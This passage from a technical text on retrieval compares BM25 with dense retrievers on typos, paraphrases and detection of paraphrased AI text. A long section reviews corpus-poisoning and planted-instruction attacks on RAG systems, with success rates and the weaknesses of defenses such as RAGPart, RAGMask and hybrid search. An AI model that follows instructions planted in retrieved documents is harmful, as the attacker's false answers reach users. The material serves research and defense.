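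Suppose a shopper wants a jacket that is waterproof or water-resistant, and also blue or black. If each vector has one position per attribute, all weighted equally, a single inner product counts the matching attributes. A waterproof blue jacket scores 2, but so does a blue and black jacket that is neither waterproof nor water-resistant. A multi-vector model can use one query vector per condition and count only the best match for each, so the second color adds nothing. The waterproof blue jacket still scores 2, but the blue and black jacket scores 1.

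Different weights would let a single vector handle this small example, but not the general case. Agarwal and colleagues proved that for $m$ conditions with $4m^2$ options each, the length of a single vector must grow exponentially with $m$. The multi-vector version needs about $m^6$ numbers in total, times an enormous constant. Even for two conditions, the construction in the proof uses 772 million yes-or-no attributes, so the theorem has no direct implications for catalogs of ordinary size.

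To test practical sizes, Agarwal and colleagues built ANDOR, a shopping benchmark with 50,000 products and queries of this form. Many of the wrong products fail only one or a few of the conditions. Without fine-tuning, multi-vector models scored 2 to 10 times as high as single-vector models. After fine-tuning, they scored about twice as high. The gap remained for Jina Embeddings v4, which produces both single-vector and multi-vector output from one network, so differences between the underlying language models can't explain it.

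Rerankers don't depend on the length of an embedding. Weller and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 profiles and 1,000 questions in a single prompt, and it answered every question correctly. But on the full dataset, a reranker would still need a first stage that finds the right profiles.

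## Query-variation experiments: misspellings and paraphrases

BM25 lost most of its score on LIMIT when synonyms replaced the one word that each question depended on. Ordinary queries contain more words, and people vary them in more ways. To build UQV100, a collection of web search queries, researchers gave crowd workers short descriptions of a need, such as finding out how much a Raspberry Pi computer costs, and asked them to write a search query for it. The workers wrote an average of 58 different queries for each need, not counting differences in spelling.

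In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval Pipelines with Query Variation Generators*, Penha, Câmara and Hauff (2021) compared pairs of query variations and labeled what had changed.

| Change | Example | Share of changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrase | "cures for a bald spot" / "cures for baldness" | 33% |
| More general or more specific | "american civil war" / "number of battles in south carolina during civil war" | 26% |
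| Naturalness (question or keywords) | "how does zinc relate to wilson's disease" / "zinc wilson's disease" | 18% |
| Different aspect | "what types of spiders can bite you while gardening" / "signs of spider bite" | 17% |
| Word order | "carotid cavernous fistula treatment" / "treatment carotid cavernous fistula" | 6% |

Penha and colleagues added misspelling as a sixth kind of query variation because the spelling in UQV100 had already been corrected. They tested only misspelling, paraphrase, naturalness and word order, since making a query more specific or asking about a different aspect of the topic changes which documents are relevant.

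### Losses for BM25 and for neural rerankers

Penha and colleagues used ten automatic methods to change 43 web queries from TREC and 200 everyday questions from the ANTIQUE dataset. They checked the paraphrases and keyword versions by hand and restored the original query whenever the meaning had changed. Synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet often changed the meaning, for example by turning "what is dark energy" into "what is blackness energy".

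The neural systems were rerankers that reordered BM25's top 100 results. These are the nDCG@10 scores on the TREC queries for BM25 alone and with rerankers built on the language models BERT and T5:

| Change to the query | Queries changed | BM25 | With BERT | With T5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0.480 | 0.645 | 0.700 |
| Two neighboring letters swapped | 43 | 0.275 | 0.416 | 0.495 |
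| One letter replaced by a nearby key | 42 | 0.244 | 0.387 | 0.446 |
| One letter replaced at random | 42 | 0.231 | 0.328 | 0.396 |
| Synonym from WordNet | 16 | 0.349 | 0.447 | 0.545 |
| Synonym from word embeddings | 27 | 0.353 | 0.472 | 0.560 |
| Translated into German and back | 23 | 0.396 | 0.547 | 0.606 |
| Paraphrased by a language model | 26 | 0.472 | 0.640 | 0.705 |
| Shortened by a language model | 35 | 0.422 | 0.536 | 0.571 |
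| Stop words removed | 37 | 0.478 | 0.639 | 0.687 |
| Two words swapped | 43 | 0.480 | 0.635 | 0.697 |

One wrong letter lowered BM25's score by 43% to 52% and T5's by 29% to 43%. The synonym rows understate the effect of synonyms because many or most of their queries did not change. In the 16 queries that a WordNet synonym did change, BM25's score fell by about 0.35 on average and T5's by about 0.42, more than with any of the misspellings. Sixteen queries are too few for a firm comparison, but replacing an important word with a synonym can clearly lower scores as much as a typo.

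T5 lost so much, despite having learned what synonyms mean, mainly because BM25's first search had already missed relevant documents. When Penha and colleagues ran BM25 with the original query and gave the changed query only to the reranker, the average loss over all kinds of change fell from about 20% to 9%, and that remaining loss came from the rerankers' own errors. None of these systems used a dense retriever for the first search, so the experiment doesn't show how embeddings would have performed.

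BM25 ignores word order, so swapping two words did not change its score. The rerankers use word order, but their scores fell by at most 0.01. Removing stop words also hardly affected BM25, since common words have low IDF weights. But it lowered BERT's score on ANTIQUE from 0.421 to 0.383. BERT does slightly better with a full question than with keywords.

Misspellings did less harm on longer queries. BM25's effectiveness fell by an average of 48% on the TREC queries, which have about 5.5 words, and 30% on the ANTIQUE questions, which have about 10.5.

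### Why a typo hurts both kinds of retriever

An inverted index has no list for a misspelled word, so BM25 ranks documents by the remaining words in the query. In "what is theraderm used for", the product name is the only informative word. When Penha and colleagues changed it to "thrraderm", nDCG@10 with the BERT reranker fell from 1 to 0.

Typos in the documents can make BM25's rankings even worse. In the earlier example collection of 10,000 documents, a misspelling that occurs in a single document has an IDF of 8.8, compared with 5.3 for a correctly spelled word that occurs in 50 documents. If a user makes the same mistake, BM25 will probably rank that document first, whatever it is about.

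Typos can hurt dense retrievers more than BM25, even though dense retrievers don't need exact matches and BERT can process any string by splitting it into fragments from its vocabulary. In *Dealing with Typos for BERT-based Passage Retrieval and Ranking*, Zhuang and Zuccon (2021) put one typo into each of nearly 7,000 MS MARCO queries. BM25's MRR@10 fell from 0.187 to 0.120, a loss of 36%. A BERT-based dense retriever's score fell from 0.296 to 0.141, a loss of 52%, which left it only slightly ahead of BM25.

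Zhuang and Zuccon traced dense retrievers' trouble with misspellings to BERT's tokenizer in a second paper, *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers* (2022). BERT's vocabulary contains "information" as a single token, but the tokenizer splits "infromation" into "in", "fr", "oma" and "tion". The query encoder receives four fragments with little connection to the intended word. Every typo in the experiment changed at least one token, and 77% changed two or three, in queries that averaged seven tokens. The more tokens changed, the further the query's embedding moved and the worse the results became.

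### Training a dense retriever to tolerate typos

The simplest remedy is to put typos into the training data. In their first paper, Zhuang and Zuccon gave each training query a 50% chance of receiving one. This cut the dense retriever's performance loss on misspelled queries from 52% to 27% and did not hurt its results on correctly spelled ones.

The second paper added two more remedies. CharacterBERT, a variant of BERT, builds one vector for each word from its letters, so a typo no longer breaks the word into fragments. Self-Teaching trains the model to score passages the same way for a misspelled query $q'$ as for the correct query $q$. The model turns its scores for a set of passages into probabilities, and training adds a penalty for the difference to the usual contrastive loss:

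$$L = L_{\text{contrastive}}(q)+\sum_{p} P(p\mid q')\,\log\frac{P(p\mid q')}{P(p\mid q)}$$

Suppose the model assigns two passages probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the correctly spelled query, and 0.5 each for the misspelled one. The penalty is then 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. It would be zero if the probabilities were the same for both queries. For this penalty, training treats the correctly spelled query's probabilities as a fixed target, so the model can't reduce the penalty by making that query's rankings worse.

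The table shows MRR@10 on MS MARCO.

| Retriever | Correct queries | With one typo | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 0.187 | 0.095 | 49% |
| BERT | 0.325 | 0.136 | 58% |
| ANCE | 0.330 | 0.200 | 39% |
| TCT-ColBERTv2 | 0.358 | 0.199 | 44% |
| BERT, typos in training | 0.325 | 0.215 | 34% |
| BERT, Self-Teaching | 0.331 | 0.228 | 31% |
| CharacterBERT | 0.327 | 0.159 | 51% |
| CharacterBERT, typos in training | 0.331 | 0.251 | 24% |
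| CharacterBERT, Self-Teaching | 0.325 | 0.263 | 19% |

BM25's score fell more than in the first study, probably because this time the typos never fell on stop words. ANCE and TCT-ColBERTv2, two dense retrievers with more elaborate training but no special treatment of typos, lost a smaller share of their scores than BM25 did. So the first study's finding that dense retrieval is more sensitive to typos than BM25 depended on which dense model was tested.

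CharacterBERT has to encode both queries and passages, because using ordinary BERT for the passages worked much worse. Switching to it means embedding the whole collection again. Training on typos doesn't guarantee a usable result either. For "sydeny climate", a real query in MS MARCO, the first study's standard model didn't rank the relevant passage in its top 1,000. The model trained on typos ranked it 127th, still too low for most RAG prompts.

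### Correcting the spelling or matching parts of words

Many search engines correct misspellings in the query before searching, which can help both BM25 and embeddings and requires no change to the index. However, a spell-checker may replace an unfamiliar name such as "Furset" with a common word. The software can reduce this risk by keeping any word that occurs in the collection, but it will then also keep any typo that occurs there.

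A lexical search engine can also index short pieces of words. "Information" and "infromation" share five of their nine three-letter pieces (inf, mat, ati, tio and ion), so the misspelled query can still match. But this method makes the index larger and returns more false matches, because unintended words share pieces with the query too. "Infromation" shares four with "formation", for example.

### Retrievers built on large language models

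In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) repeated these tests with eight embedding models, six of them built on large language models. They adapted Penha and colleagues' methods and took the typos from Zhuang and Zuccon.

A typo lowered the nDCG@10 of Contriever, an older BERT-style model, by about 42% on MS MARCO. BGE-M3's score fell by about 17%, and the scores of three general-purpose models built on large language models (Qwen3-Embedding, Linq and GTE) fell by only 6% to 12%. Li and colleagues left BM25 out of the comparison, but similar typos lowered its MRR@10 by 36% to 49% in the earlier studies. The measures differ, but hardly enough to explain such a large gap. The best current embedding models therefore seem to handle typos much better than BM25.

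Li and colleagues think that training on large amounts of messy web text may be responsible, but they didn't test this. DIVER and ReasonEmbed, which are built on large language models and specialize in queries that need reasoning, still lost about 27%, so building on a large language model isn't enough by itself.

Synonyms remained a problem for every model. Replacing one word with a synonym lowered scores on MS MARCO by 22% to 27%, and paraphrasing the whole query lowered them by 13% to 20%. A good synonym should barely move a query's embedding, so the test itself probably explains part of the loss. Penha and colleagues had rejected 63% of the WordNet replacements and 37% of those from word embeddings on the TREC queries. Li and colleagues used both methods on thousands of queries and don't describe checking theirs. One of their examples changes "when did the apple iphone se come out" to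 "when did the apple iphone se arriving out". If a replacement changes the meaning, a good retriever should return different documents, but the test counts this as a failure.

Query length mattered here too. Paraphrasing cost only about 3% on HotpotQA, whose questions average 17.6 words, compared with 6 on MS MARCO.

Changes that BM25 ignores can affect embeddings. On Natural Questions, swapping two words lowered Contriever's performance by about 3% and that of several of the newer models by more. Removing stop words lowered BGE-M3's performance by about 20%. The sensitivity to word order may be because each token in most large language models can draw only on earlier ones, so moving a word changes the input to everything after it. Li and colleagues tested this explanation by letting every token in a small Qwen3 model draw on the whole text and then training the model further. Robustness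 didn't consistently improve, though they note that the training may have been too short.

Larger models generally did better within the Qwen3 family. On Natural Questions, the loss from typos fell from 17.4% with 0.6 billion parameters to 10.1% with 8 billion. Size helped less with paraphrases and word order.

Li and colleagues also found that models whose document embeddings point in similar directions tend to be more sensitive to typos. On Natural Questions, the correlation across seven models was 0.92. They then trained the small Qwen3 model to spread its embeddings out. This lowered the average cosine similarity between documents in one collection from 0.80 to 0.14 without hurting retrieval, but it did not make the model consistently more robust. Having similar embeddings may therefore be a sign of fragility without causing it. GTE was the most stable model overall, but its developers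 haven't published enough about its training to explain why.

### Finding paraphrased machine-written text

BM25 can be very robust to paraphrasing when the query is a long text. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) studied a case in which someone rewords a text to hide that a language model wrote it.

Krishna and colleagues built DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter paraphrasing model that can replace words and reorder content. Its paraphrases evaded most existing detectors of AI-generated text. As a defense, the researchers propose that the company running a language model store everything the model writes. To check a suspicious text, the company searches the store and flags the text if the best match is similar enough. The researchers set the similarity threshold so that only 1% of human-written texts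 would be flagged.

One version of the detector searches with BM25 and then measures the word overlap between the text and the best match. The other compares embeddings from P-SP, a model trained on paraphrases. The table shows the percentage of machine-written answers, each about 300 tokens long, that were detected after the heaviest paraphrasing.

| Detector | GPT2-XL | OPT-13B | GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
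| Watermark in the generated text | 55.8 | 51.4 | not tested |
| OpenAI's classifier | 32.7 | 21.6 | 38.1 |
| Embeddings, 3,000 texts from the same model | 87.7 | 85.3 | 85.1 |
| BM25, same store | 97.8 | 97.3 | 96.2 |
| Embeddings, with 6,000 texts from the other two models added | 75.4 | 76.4 | 84.6 |
| BM25, same store | 95.2 | 94.4 | 96.0 |
| Embeddings, with 43,000 unrelated chatbot responses added instead | 84.8 | 84.7 | 84.9 |
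| BM25, same store | 97.5 | 97.3 | 95.5 |

BM25 did better because a long text keeps many of its words when paraphrased. DIPPER's heaviest setting aims to change about 60% of the words, which would leave about 120 of 300 tokens, probably including many names and technical terms. Few other texts in the store share that combination. DIPPER also reorders the text, but this makes no difference to BM25. When Krishna and colleagues shortened the paraphrased texts to 20 words, BM25 detected fewer than 25% of them. The detection rate rose quickly with length and began to level off at about 50 words.

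The embeddings probably did worse because the task is to find a copy, and similar meaning is weak evidence of copying. Any two answers to the same question mean similar things, even if a person wrote one of them. For GPT2-XL, adding the 6,000 texts that answered the same questions as the original 3,000 lowered the embeddings' detection rate by 12 points, while adding 43,000 unrelated texts lowered it by only 3. P-SP is also a simple model that averages word vectors, so a current embedding model might do better.

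The method remained fairly effective in larger stores. As the store grew from 1 million to 15 million texts, detection fell from 98.3% to 97.3% for text in the style of old books and from 90.0% to 80.4% for text in the style of Wikipedia. BM25 outperformed the embeddings throughout.

Krishna and colleagues paraphrased each text only once. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) reports that five rounds of paraphrasing can reduce the accuracy of retrieval-based detection by 75%, although it is unclear how much of the original meaning survives. This kind of detection also requires a company to store all of its model's output, which raises privacy concerns, and it can't cover models that people run on their own computers.

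### Rewriting queries and expanding documents

For short queries, a system can add the missing words at search time or in advance. Penha and colleagues tested RM3, a later version of the query expansion that Okapi used. RM3 raised BM25's nDCG@10 from 0.480 to 0.516 on correctly spelled TREC queries. When two letters in the query were swapped, BM25 scored 0.275 with or without RM3. Expansion can't repair a failed first search, and it always requires a second one. On ANTIQUE, it slightly lowered the score even for correctly spelled queries.

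Query rewriting replaces the user's words before the search, which can fix both typos and vocabulary mismatch. For example, translation into German and back happened to change "what is sosiology" to "what is sociology" and raised BERT's nDCG@10 by 0.47. But rewriting can also remove a query's meaning. The model that Penha and colleagues used to shorten queries reduced "if i had a bad breath what should i do" to "if i had a". A current language model would rarely make such a mistake, but using one makes each search slower and more expensive.

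Searching with several versions of the query and merging the results is safer than relying on one rewrite. When Penha and colleagues merged the rankings for all their changed queries with reciprocal rank fusion, BM25 scored 0.475, almost the same as with the original query. T5 scored 0.645, still well below its original 0.700. If the system could always pick the best version of each query, BM25 would reach 0.540 and T5 0.760. Rewriting therefore has considerable potential, but in practice the best version isn't known in advance.

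Document expansion, as in docT5query, SPLADE and Anthropic's notes, happens during indexing, so expanding a document once can help every later search without slowing it down. But the added text makes the index larger, and the expansion model has to predict which words people will use.

Adding variant terms to documents is feasible for synonyms but not for typos. "Information" has about 600 possible misspellings with a single wrong, missing, extra or swapped letter. Adding them all to every document would be wasteful, so a system with expanded documents still needs spelling correction or a retriever that tolerates typos.

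## Poisoned collections: documents written to be retrieved

In corpus poisoning, an attacker adds documents to a collection so that the retriever returns them and they mislead the reader or the language model. The attacker needs only a way to add text. Anyone can edit Wikipedia or publish a web page, and a customer may be able to post in a forum that a company's chatbot searches. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, cite a conservative estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

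For a planted document to work, the retriever must rank it among the top results, and the language model must then give the answer the attacker wants. In one of Zou and colleagues' tests, planted texts written only to rank highly filled all five places in the results but produced the attacker's answer to just 3% of the questions. BM25 and dense retrieval differ in how easily an attacker can get a document into the top results.

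### Different weak points

The traditional attack on word matching is keyword stuffing. According to *Led to Mislead* (Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi et al., 2026), spammers inflated term frequencies to raise their pages' ranks, and simple filters often caught them. Saturation limits what a repeated word can add to a BM25 score, but each word has its own ceiling, so a document can score higher by matching more of the query's words. For a query of five equally rare words, with $k_1 = 1.2$ and documents of average length, a document that repeats just one of the words 50 times scores 2.15 times one word's IDF, while a document that contains each word once scores 5 times that IDF.

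Length normalization makes it hard to target many queries with one document. With $b$ at 0.75, a single occurrence of a query term in a document ten times the average length adds only 0.21 times the term's IDF. But an attacker who can predict a particular query can write a short document for it, and neither of BM25's parameters penalizes that. BM25 can't distinguish such a document from a good answer, because both contain the query's words.

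Dense retrievers are vulnerable in a different way, because a document's embedding can lie near those of many queries at once, even if the text shares no words with them. Someone with a copy of the model can optimize a text for this, and the retriever may then return it for queries that nobody foresaw.

Some models make poisoning easier by scoring with a plain inner product, which grows with the length of the document's vector. If the query vector has length 1, a document vector of length 4 with a cosine similarity of 0.3 scores 1.2, while one of length 1 with a similarity of 0.9 scores only 0.9. An April 2026 robustness study by Li and colleagues links the extreme vulnerability of the dense retriever Contriever to this effect.

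### Passages that match unseen questions

Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, tried to get a few planted passages retrieved for as many questions as possible. They optimized 50-token passages against training questions, then counted the test questions for which at least one planted passage reached the top 20. Both collections held millions of passages. The table shows success rates in percent.

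| Retriever | Natural Questions, 1 planted | Natural Questions, 10 planted | Natural Questions, 50 planted | MS MARCO, 50 planted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contriever, no labeled training data | 84.2 | 98.1 | 99.4 | 98.6 |
| Contriever, trained on MS MARCO | 0.5 | 52.5 | 80.9 | 34.9 |
| ANCE | 1.0 | 14.7 | 34.3 | 11.6 |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0 | 10.6 | 28.3 | 16.3 |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0 | 3.8 | 18.8 | 13.9 |
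| ColBERT | 0.1 | 3.0 | 11.5 | not tested |

With 500 planted passages, each single-vector model failed on at least half of the Natural Questions test set. Planted passages also worked in collections they were not written for. Fifty passages optimized against Contriever on Natural Questions reached the top 20 for 94% of FiQA's finance questions and 70% of ArguAna's queries.

The poisoned passages did not work on models other than the one they were written for. Success was below 0.5% even between the two versions of Contriever, so this attacker has to know which model the system uses. The passages also read unnaturally, which makes them easier to filter out. When Zhong and colleagues required each of ten passages to carry a fixed piece of misinformation, Contriever still retrieved at least one of them for 60% of the questions.

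Zhong and colleagues planted the 50 passages written for Contriever and searched with BM25, then repeated the test with 50 passages optimized for BM25 itself. Neither attack succeeded on any question. In the second test, the optimization produced only repeated common words, presumably because those are the words that different questions share. Such words have very low IDF weights, and because of saturation, repeating them adds almost nothing to a passage's score.

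This experiment is good evidence that a few documents can't rank at the top of many unrelated BM25 searches. It didn't test a document written for one anticipated query, so it doesn't show whether BM25 resists that attack.

Li and colleagues planted 50 documents in a similar attack on newer dense models. The table again shows the percentage of test questions with at least one planted document in the top 20 results.

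| Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contriever | 94.8 | 89.3 | 99.5 |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2 | 6.1 | 55.0 |
| Linq | 14.8 | 0.7 | 43.8 |
| DIVER | 20.7 | 8.4 | 13.5 |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9 | 10.1 | 24.1 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 5.2 | 0.3 | 11.0 |
| ReasonIR | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| GTE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The best current models are much harder to attack in this way than Contriever. Larger models may also be more resistant, since the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from 25.1% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 11.0% for the largest. Documents written to attack one model succeeded against another less than 1% of the time for every pair of models. This test also omits BM25, partly because the attack needs a model with learned parameters.

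The low numbers may partly reflect a weak attack. In a related test in *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025), attacks on the dense model Multilingual E5 succeeded 16% of the time after 30 rounds of optimization and 90% after 100. Li and colleagues also note that an attacker without access to a model could train an imitation of it and attack that, but they did not test this.

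### Documents written for one question

Most attackers probably care about a few particular questions, such as which product to buy or whether a company is going bankrupt. *PoisonedRAG* studies this case. Zou and colleagues chose 100 questions from each of three datasets, picked a wrong answer to each, and planted five texts per question in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. The attacker could not see the collection, the retriever or the language model.

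With the language model PaLM 2, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the targeted questions on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS MARCO. Results with seven other models were similar. Giving the attacker full access to the retriever made little difference. Without that access, the attack still succeeded at least 94% of the time in a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages.

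The setup favored the attacker. The system retrieved five passages and there were five planted texts per question, so almost everything in the prompt was usually false. When the system retrieved 50 passages on HotpotQA, the attack's success rate fell to 41%, which is still high for five planted texts among 50. An agent that searched in several steps gave the attacker's answer to between 52% and 72% of the questions. The language models in this study are also old now.

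Zou and colleagues tested only dense retrievers, but two later papers tested attacks of this kind on BM25. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) presents an attack called AuthChain. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) presents one called P³A and tests it with a reranker after the search. All figures are percentages.

| Attack and measure | Retriever | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
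| AuthChain, planted text retrieved | Contriever | 94 | 91 | 98 |
| | BM25 | 98 | 98 | 82 |
| AuthChain, attack succeeded | Contriever | 74 | 74 | 90 |
| | BM25 | 84 | 83 | 79 |
| P³A, attack succeeded | Contriever | 72.2 | 53.0 | 72.8 |
| | BM25 | 48.6 | 44.4 | 67.6 |

BM25 was more vulnerable than Contriever to AuthChain on two of the three datasets and less vulnerable to P³A on all three. Both attacks succeeded against BM25 far more often than the attack in Zhong and colleagues' test, which had a 0% success rate. BM25 offers little protection when the attacker knows the question, as one would expect from its scoring formula.

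*Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) compared the two kinds of retriever on attacks that plant instructions for the language model. Across 14 combinations of attack and starting rank, with 55 queries, the attacks did somewhat better under dense retrieval, but nearly all of the difference came from a single attack.

The choice of dense model can matter as much as the choice between dense retrieval and BM25. In *Divide and Doubt* (2026), Contriever returned 86% of the planted passages, ANCE 81%, and a version of DPR only 43%.

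### Thornton's test of hybrid retrieval

A document optimized for an embedding model usually ranks low under BM25, so merging the two rankings should push it down. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) tested this on 67,941 posts from a computer security question-and-answer site. Each attack planted two documents, one that looked harmless and one with harmful instructions, and succeeded only if the retriever returned both in the top five for a target query.

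Thornton counted an attack as fully successful only if the retriever returned both documents for the target query and rarely returned them for harmless queries, with 30% as the limit.

The hybrid used a weighted sum of normalized scores, with a weight of $\alpha$ on the embedding score and $1 - \alpha$ on the BM25 score. For example, at $\alpha = 0.7$, a planted document with the highest possible embedding score (1) and the lowest possible BM25 score (0) gets 0.70. A genuine post with 0.8 for embeddings and 0.6 for BM25 gets 0.56 + 0.18 = 0.74 and ranks above it.

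| Attack optimized for | Search | Posts | Trials | Both retrieved | Fully successful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embeddings | Embeddings only | 67,941 | 50 | 38% | 6% |
| Embeddings | Hybrid, α = 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 | 67,941 | 50 | 0% | 0% |
| Embeddings and BM25 | Hybrid, α = 0.7 | 2,000 | 25 | 100% | 20% |
| Embeddings and BM25 | Hybrid, α = 0.5 | 2,000 | 25 | 100% | 36% |
| Embeddings and BM25 | Hybrid, α = 0.3 | 2,000 | 25 | 100% | 44% |

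Adding BM25 stopped every attack optimized for the embedding model alone. Just adding keywords to the planted documents didn't restore the attack in any of 25 configurations. But when Thornton optimized the documents for both retrievers together, the hybrid retriever returned both planted documents every time.

The joint attack on hybrid retrieval did better than the simpler attack on embeddings alone on both measures. Both documents reached the top five in 100% of trials with the joint attack and 38% with the simpler one. When the documents also had to stay hidden, the figures were 20% to 44% and 6%. Thornton concludes that hybrid retrieval still makes attacks significantly harder, but does so by comparing the 20% to 44% with the 38%, which doesn't require the documents to stay hidden.

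The joint attack had only 2,000 posts to compete with, about a thirty-fourth of the full collection, and reaching the top five is much easier in a small collection, so its result doesn't show that the hybrid is less safe. Thornton doesn't report running the joint attack on the full collection or against embeddings alone, so the experiment can't show how well the hybrid protects against an attacker who prepares for it.

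The recommended setting is also doubtful. Thornton advises an $\alpha$ of 0.5 or less, but all three weights stopped the simpler attack equally well, and the joint attack succeeded most often at the lowest weight. With 25 trials per setting, the difference between 20% and 44% could be chance, but these results don't support giving BM25 more weight.

The measure of full success also has problems. Full successes fell from three in 50 trials with embeddings alone to none in 50 with BM25 added, a drop that could easily be chance. The paper also gives two different figures, 62% and 48%, for how often the documents stayed hidden in what seem to be the same 50 trials.

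On Wikipedia text, the hybrid didn't block any retrieval. In 25 attacks on a sample of 2,000 articles, both planted documents reached the top five every time, with or without BM25. Thornton counts all of these attacks as failures because the documents also appeared for nearly all the harmless queries, though an attacker who doesn't care about staying hidden would count them as successes. The hybrid probably didn't help here because few Wikipedia articles contain security terms, so the planted documents had little competition for those words.

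The remaining result, a drop from 19 trials in 50 to none, is far too large to be chance. It also agrees with Zhong and colleagues' finding that passages written for Contriever had no effect on BM25. Hybrid retrieval can therefore stop attackers who optimize only for the embedding model, at least in a collection with many genuine documents on the target subject. There is no good evidence that it stops attackers who also predict the query's words. Merging may even help a document that both retrievers rank highly, because it favors documents that appear in both lists.

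Thornton didn't measure how the hybrid affected ordinary searches. A weighted sum seldom lowers average accuracy much on public benchmarks, so many systems would probably lose little or no accuracy by using this defense.

### Defenses at the retrieval stage, and their cost

Other defenses try to filter out planted documents, rerank them or reduce their influence on the search. A simple filter removes text with high perplexity, which is text that a language model predicts poorly. Pathmanathan and colleagues measured an average perplexity of 143 for ordinary Natural Questions documents. The figure was 5,726 for documents optimized for ANCE, which makes them easy to detect, but 113 for those optimized for Multilingual E5 and 74 for planted documents that a language model had written in fluent English. A filter would therefore remove genuine documents before the fluent planted ones.

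Rewording the user's question before the search also helps only a little. In Zou and colleagues' tests, it lowered the attack's success rate from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. Removing exact duplicates had no effect because the planted texts all differed.

Pathmanathan and colleagues propose two stronger defenses. One of them, RAGPart, splits each document into fragments, embeds them separately and averages the embeddings in different combinations. Five fragments averaged three at a time give ten combinations. If all the manipulated text is in one fragment, four combinations exclude it, and it makes up a third of the average in the other six. RAGPart retrieves a list of results for each combination and returns the documents that appear most often across the lists.

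RAGMask instead takes a list of candidates and hides a few tokens of each document at a time. If hiding some tokens sharply lowers the document's similarity to the query, those tokens are suspicious. RAGMask removes them and ranks the candidates again.

The table shows results on Natural Questions in percent. Ordinary success means the retriever found at least one relevant document. Attack success means it returned at least one of the planted documents, which here are fluent.

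| Retriever | Ordinary success, no defense | With RAGPart | With RAGMask | Attack success, no defense | With RAGPart | With RAGMask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contriever | 78 | 54 | 69 | 91 | 6 | 8 |
| ANCE | 55 | 18 | 35 | 79 | 3 | 8 |
| Multilingual E5 | 94 | 76 | 80 | 81 | 7 | 4 |
| GTE-large | 69 | 49 | 59 | 70 | 5 | 7 |

Both defenses stop most of the attacks, but they also lower the success rate on ordinary searches, RAGPart by 18 to 37 points and RAGMask by 9 to 20, although the paper describes both as preserving it. With ANCE, RAGPart loses two thirds of the searches that would otherwise succeed. Few companies would accept a drop that large to guard against an attack that may never happen.

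The two sets of RAGMask figures also come from different settings, since RAGMask hid one token at a time in the tests of ordinary success and ten in the tests of attack success. A separate test on FiQA used the same settings for both. With a strict threshold for suspicious tokens, attack success fell from 95% to 7% and ordinary success from 74% to 66%. A looser threshold kept ordinary success at 73%, but 28% of the attacks succeeded.

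*RAGuard* (2026) reports a smaller loss of performance. Its defense removes one influential passage from the results of each query that it flags. On Natural Questions, this reduced attack success to zero with both dense retrieval and BM25. Recall@5 for one dense retriever fell from 0.318 to 0.314 at a poisoning level of 10%, and to 0.274 at 30%. But the attack was already weak, succeeding only 7% of the time against one undefended retriever, so this was a much easier test than *PoisonedRAG* would have been.

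Another approach looks for groups of suspiciously similar documents, which works best against attackers who plant many of them. In *CamoDocs* (2026), a clustering filter called TrustRAG let through 48% of the planted documents when there were 25 for each question, and attack success fell to 19%. The paper's main attack used ten per question, which makes the group less conspicuous.

Monitoring doesn't change the search results. Thornton compared how often each document appeared for sensitive queries and for harmless ones. At a threshold that would produce fewer than ten alerts a day, this method flagged 67% of the planted documents in the Wikipedia collection but only 17% of those among the security posts, where genuine documents also come up mainly for sensitive queries.

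None of these defenses deals well with a document that is relevant but false. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the example of a text that puts Mount Everest in the wrong country. Any good retriever should return it because it addresses the user's question, and they argue that only a later stage can catch the error. Such texts may not need to be optimized for the retriever. In one of Zou and colleagues' comparisons on HotpotQA, false texts without this optimization filled 99% of the top five places, and the system gave the attacker's answer to every question.

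Once a planted document has been retrieved, the language model is the last defense, and models differ greatly in how well they resist the attack. Thornton tested five models on 15 scenarios each, putting planted documents directly into the prompts. The attack succeeded in 47% of scenarios with GPT-5.3 and 93% with Llama 4.

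## BrowseComp-Plus: BM25 as an agent's search tool

A simple RAG system runs a single BM25 search, so it can miss a document whose wording differs from the query's. An agent, which is a language model that issues its own searches, reads the results and decides what to do next, can try again with different words. If "forgets my settings" returns only articles about changing the settings, the agent can search for "preferences not saved" instead. It can also correct a misspelled product name or find the right term in a partly relevant result. The agent's knowledge of language thus partly makes up for the lack of an embedding model.

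But the agent has to detect that its results are poor, and every search takes time and uses up part of the model's context window.

### The benchmark

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a test of how much the retriever matters to such agents. Its questions come from BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are short but very hard to find. One question is which school an artist mentioned in a November 2019 interview. The artist is identified only through clues, such as a hometown that had about 114,000 people in 2019 and got the current spelling of its name around 1316.

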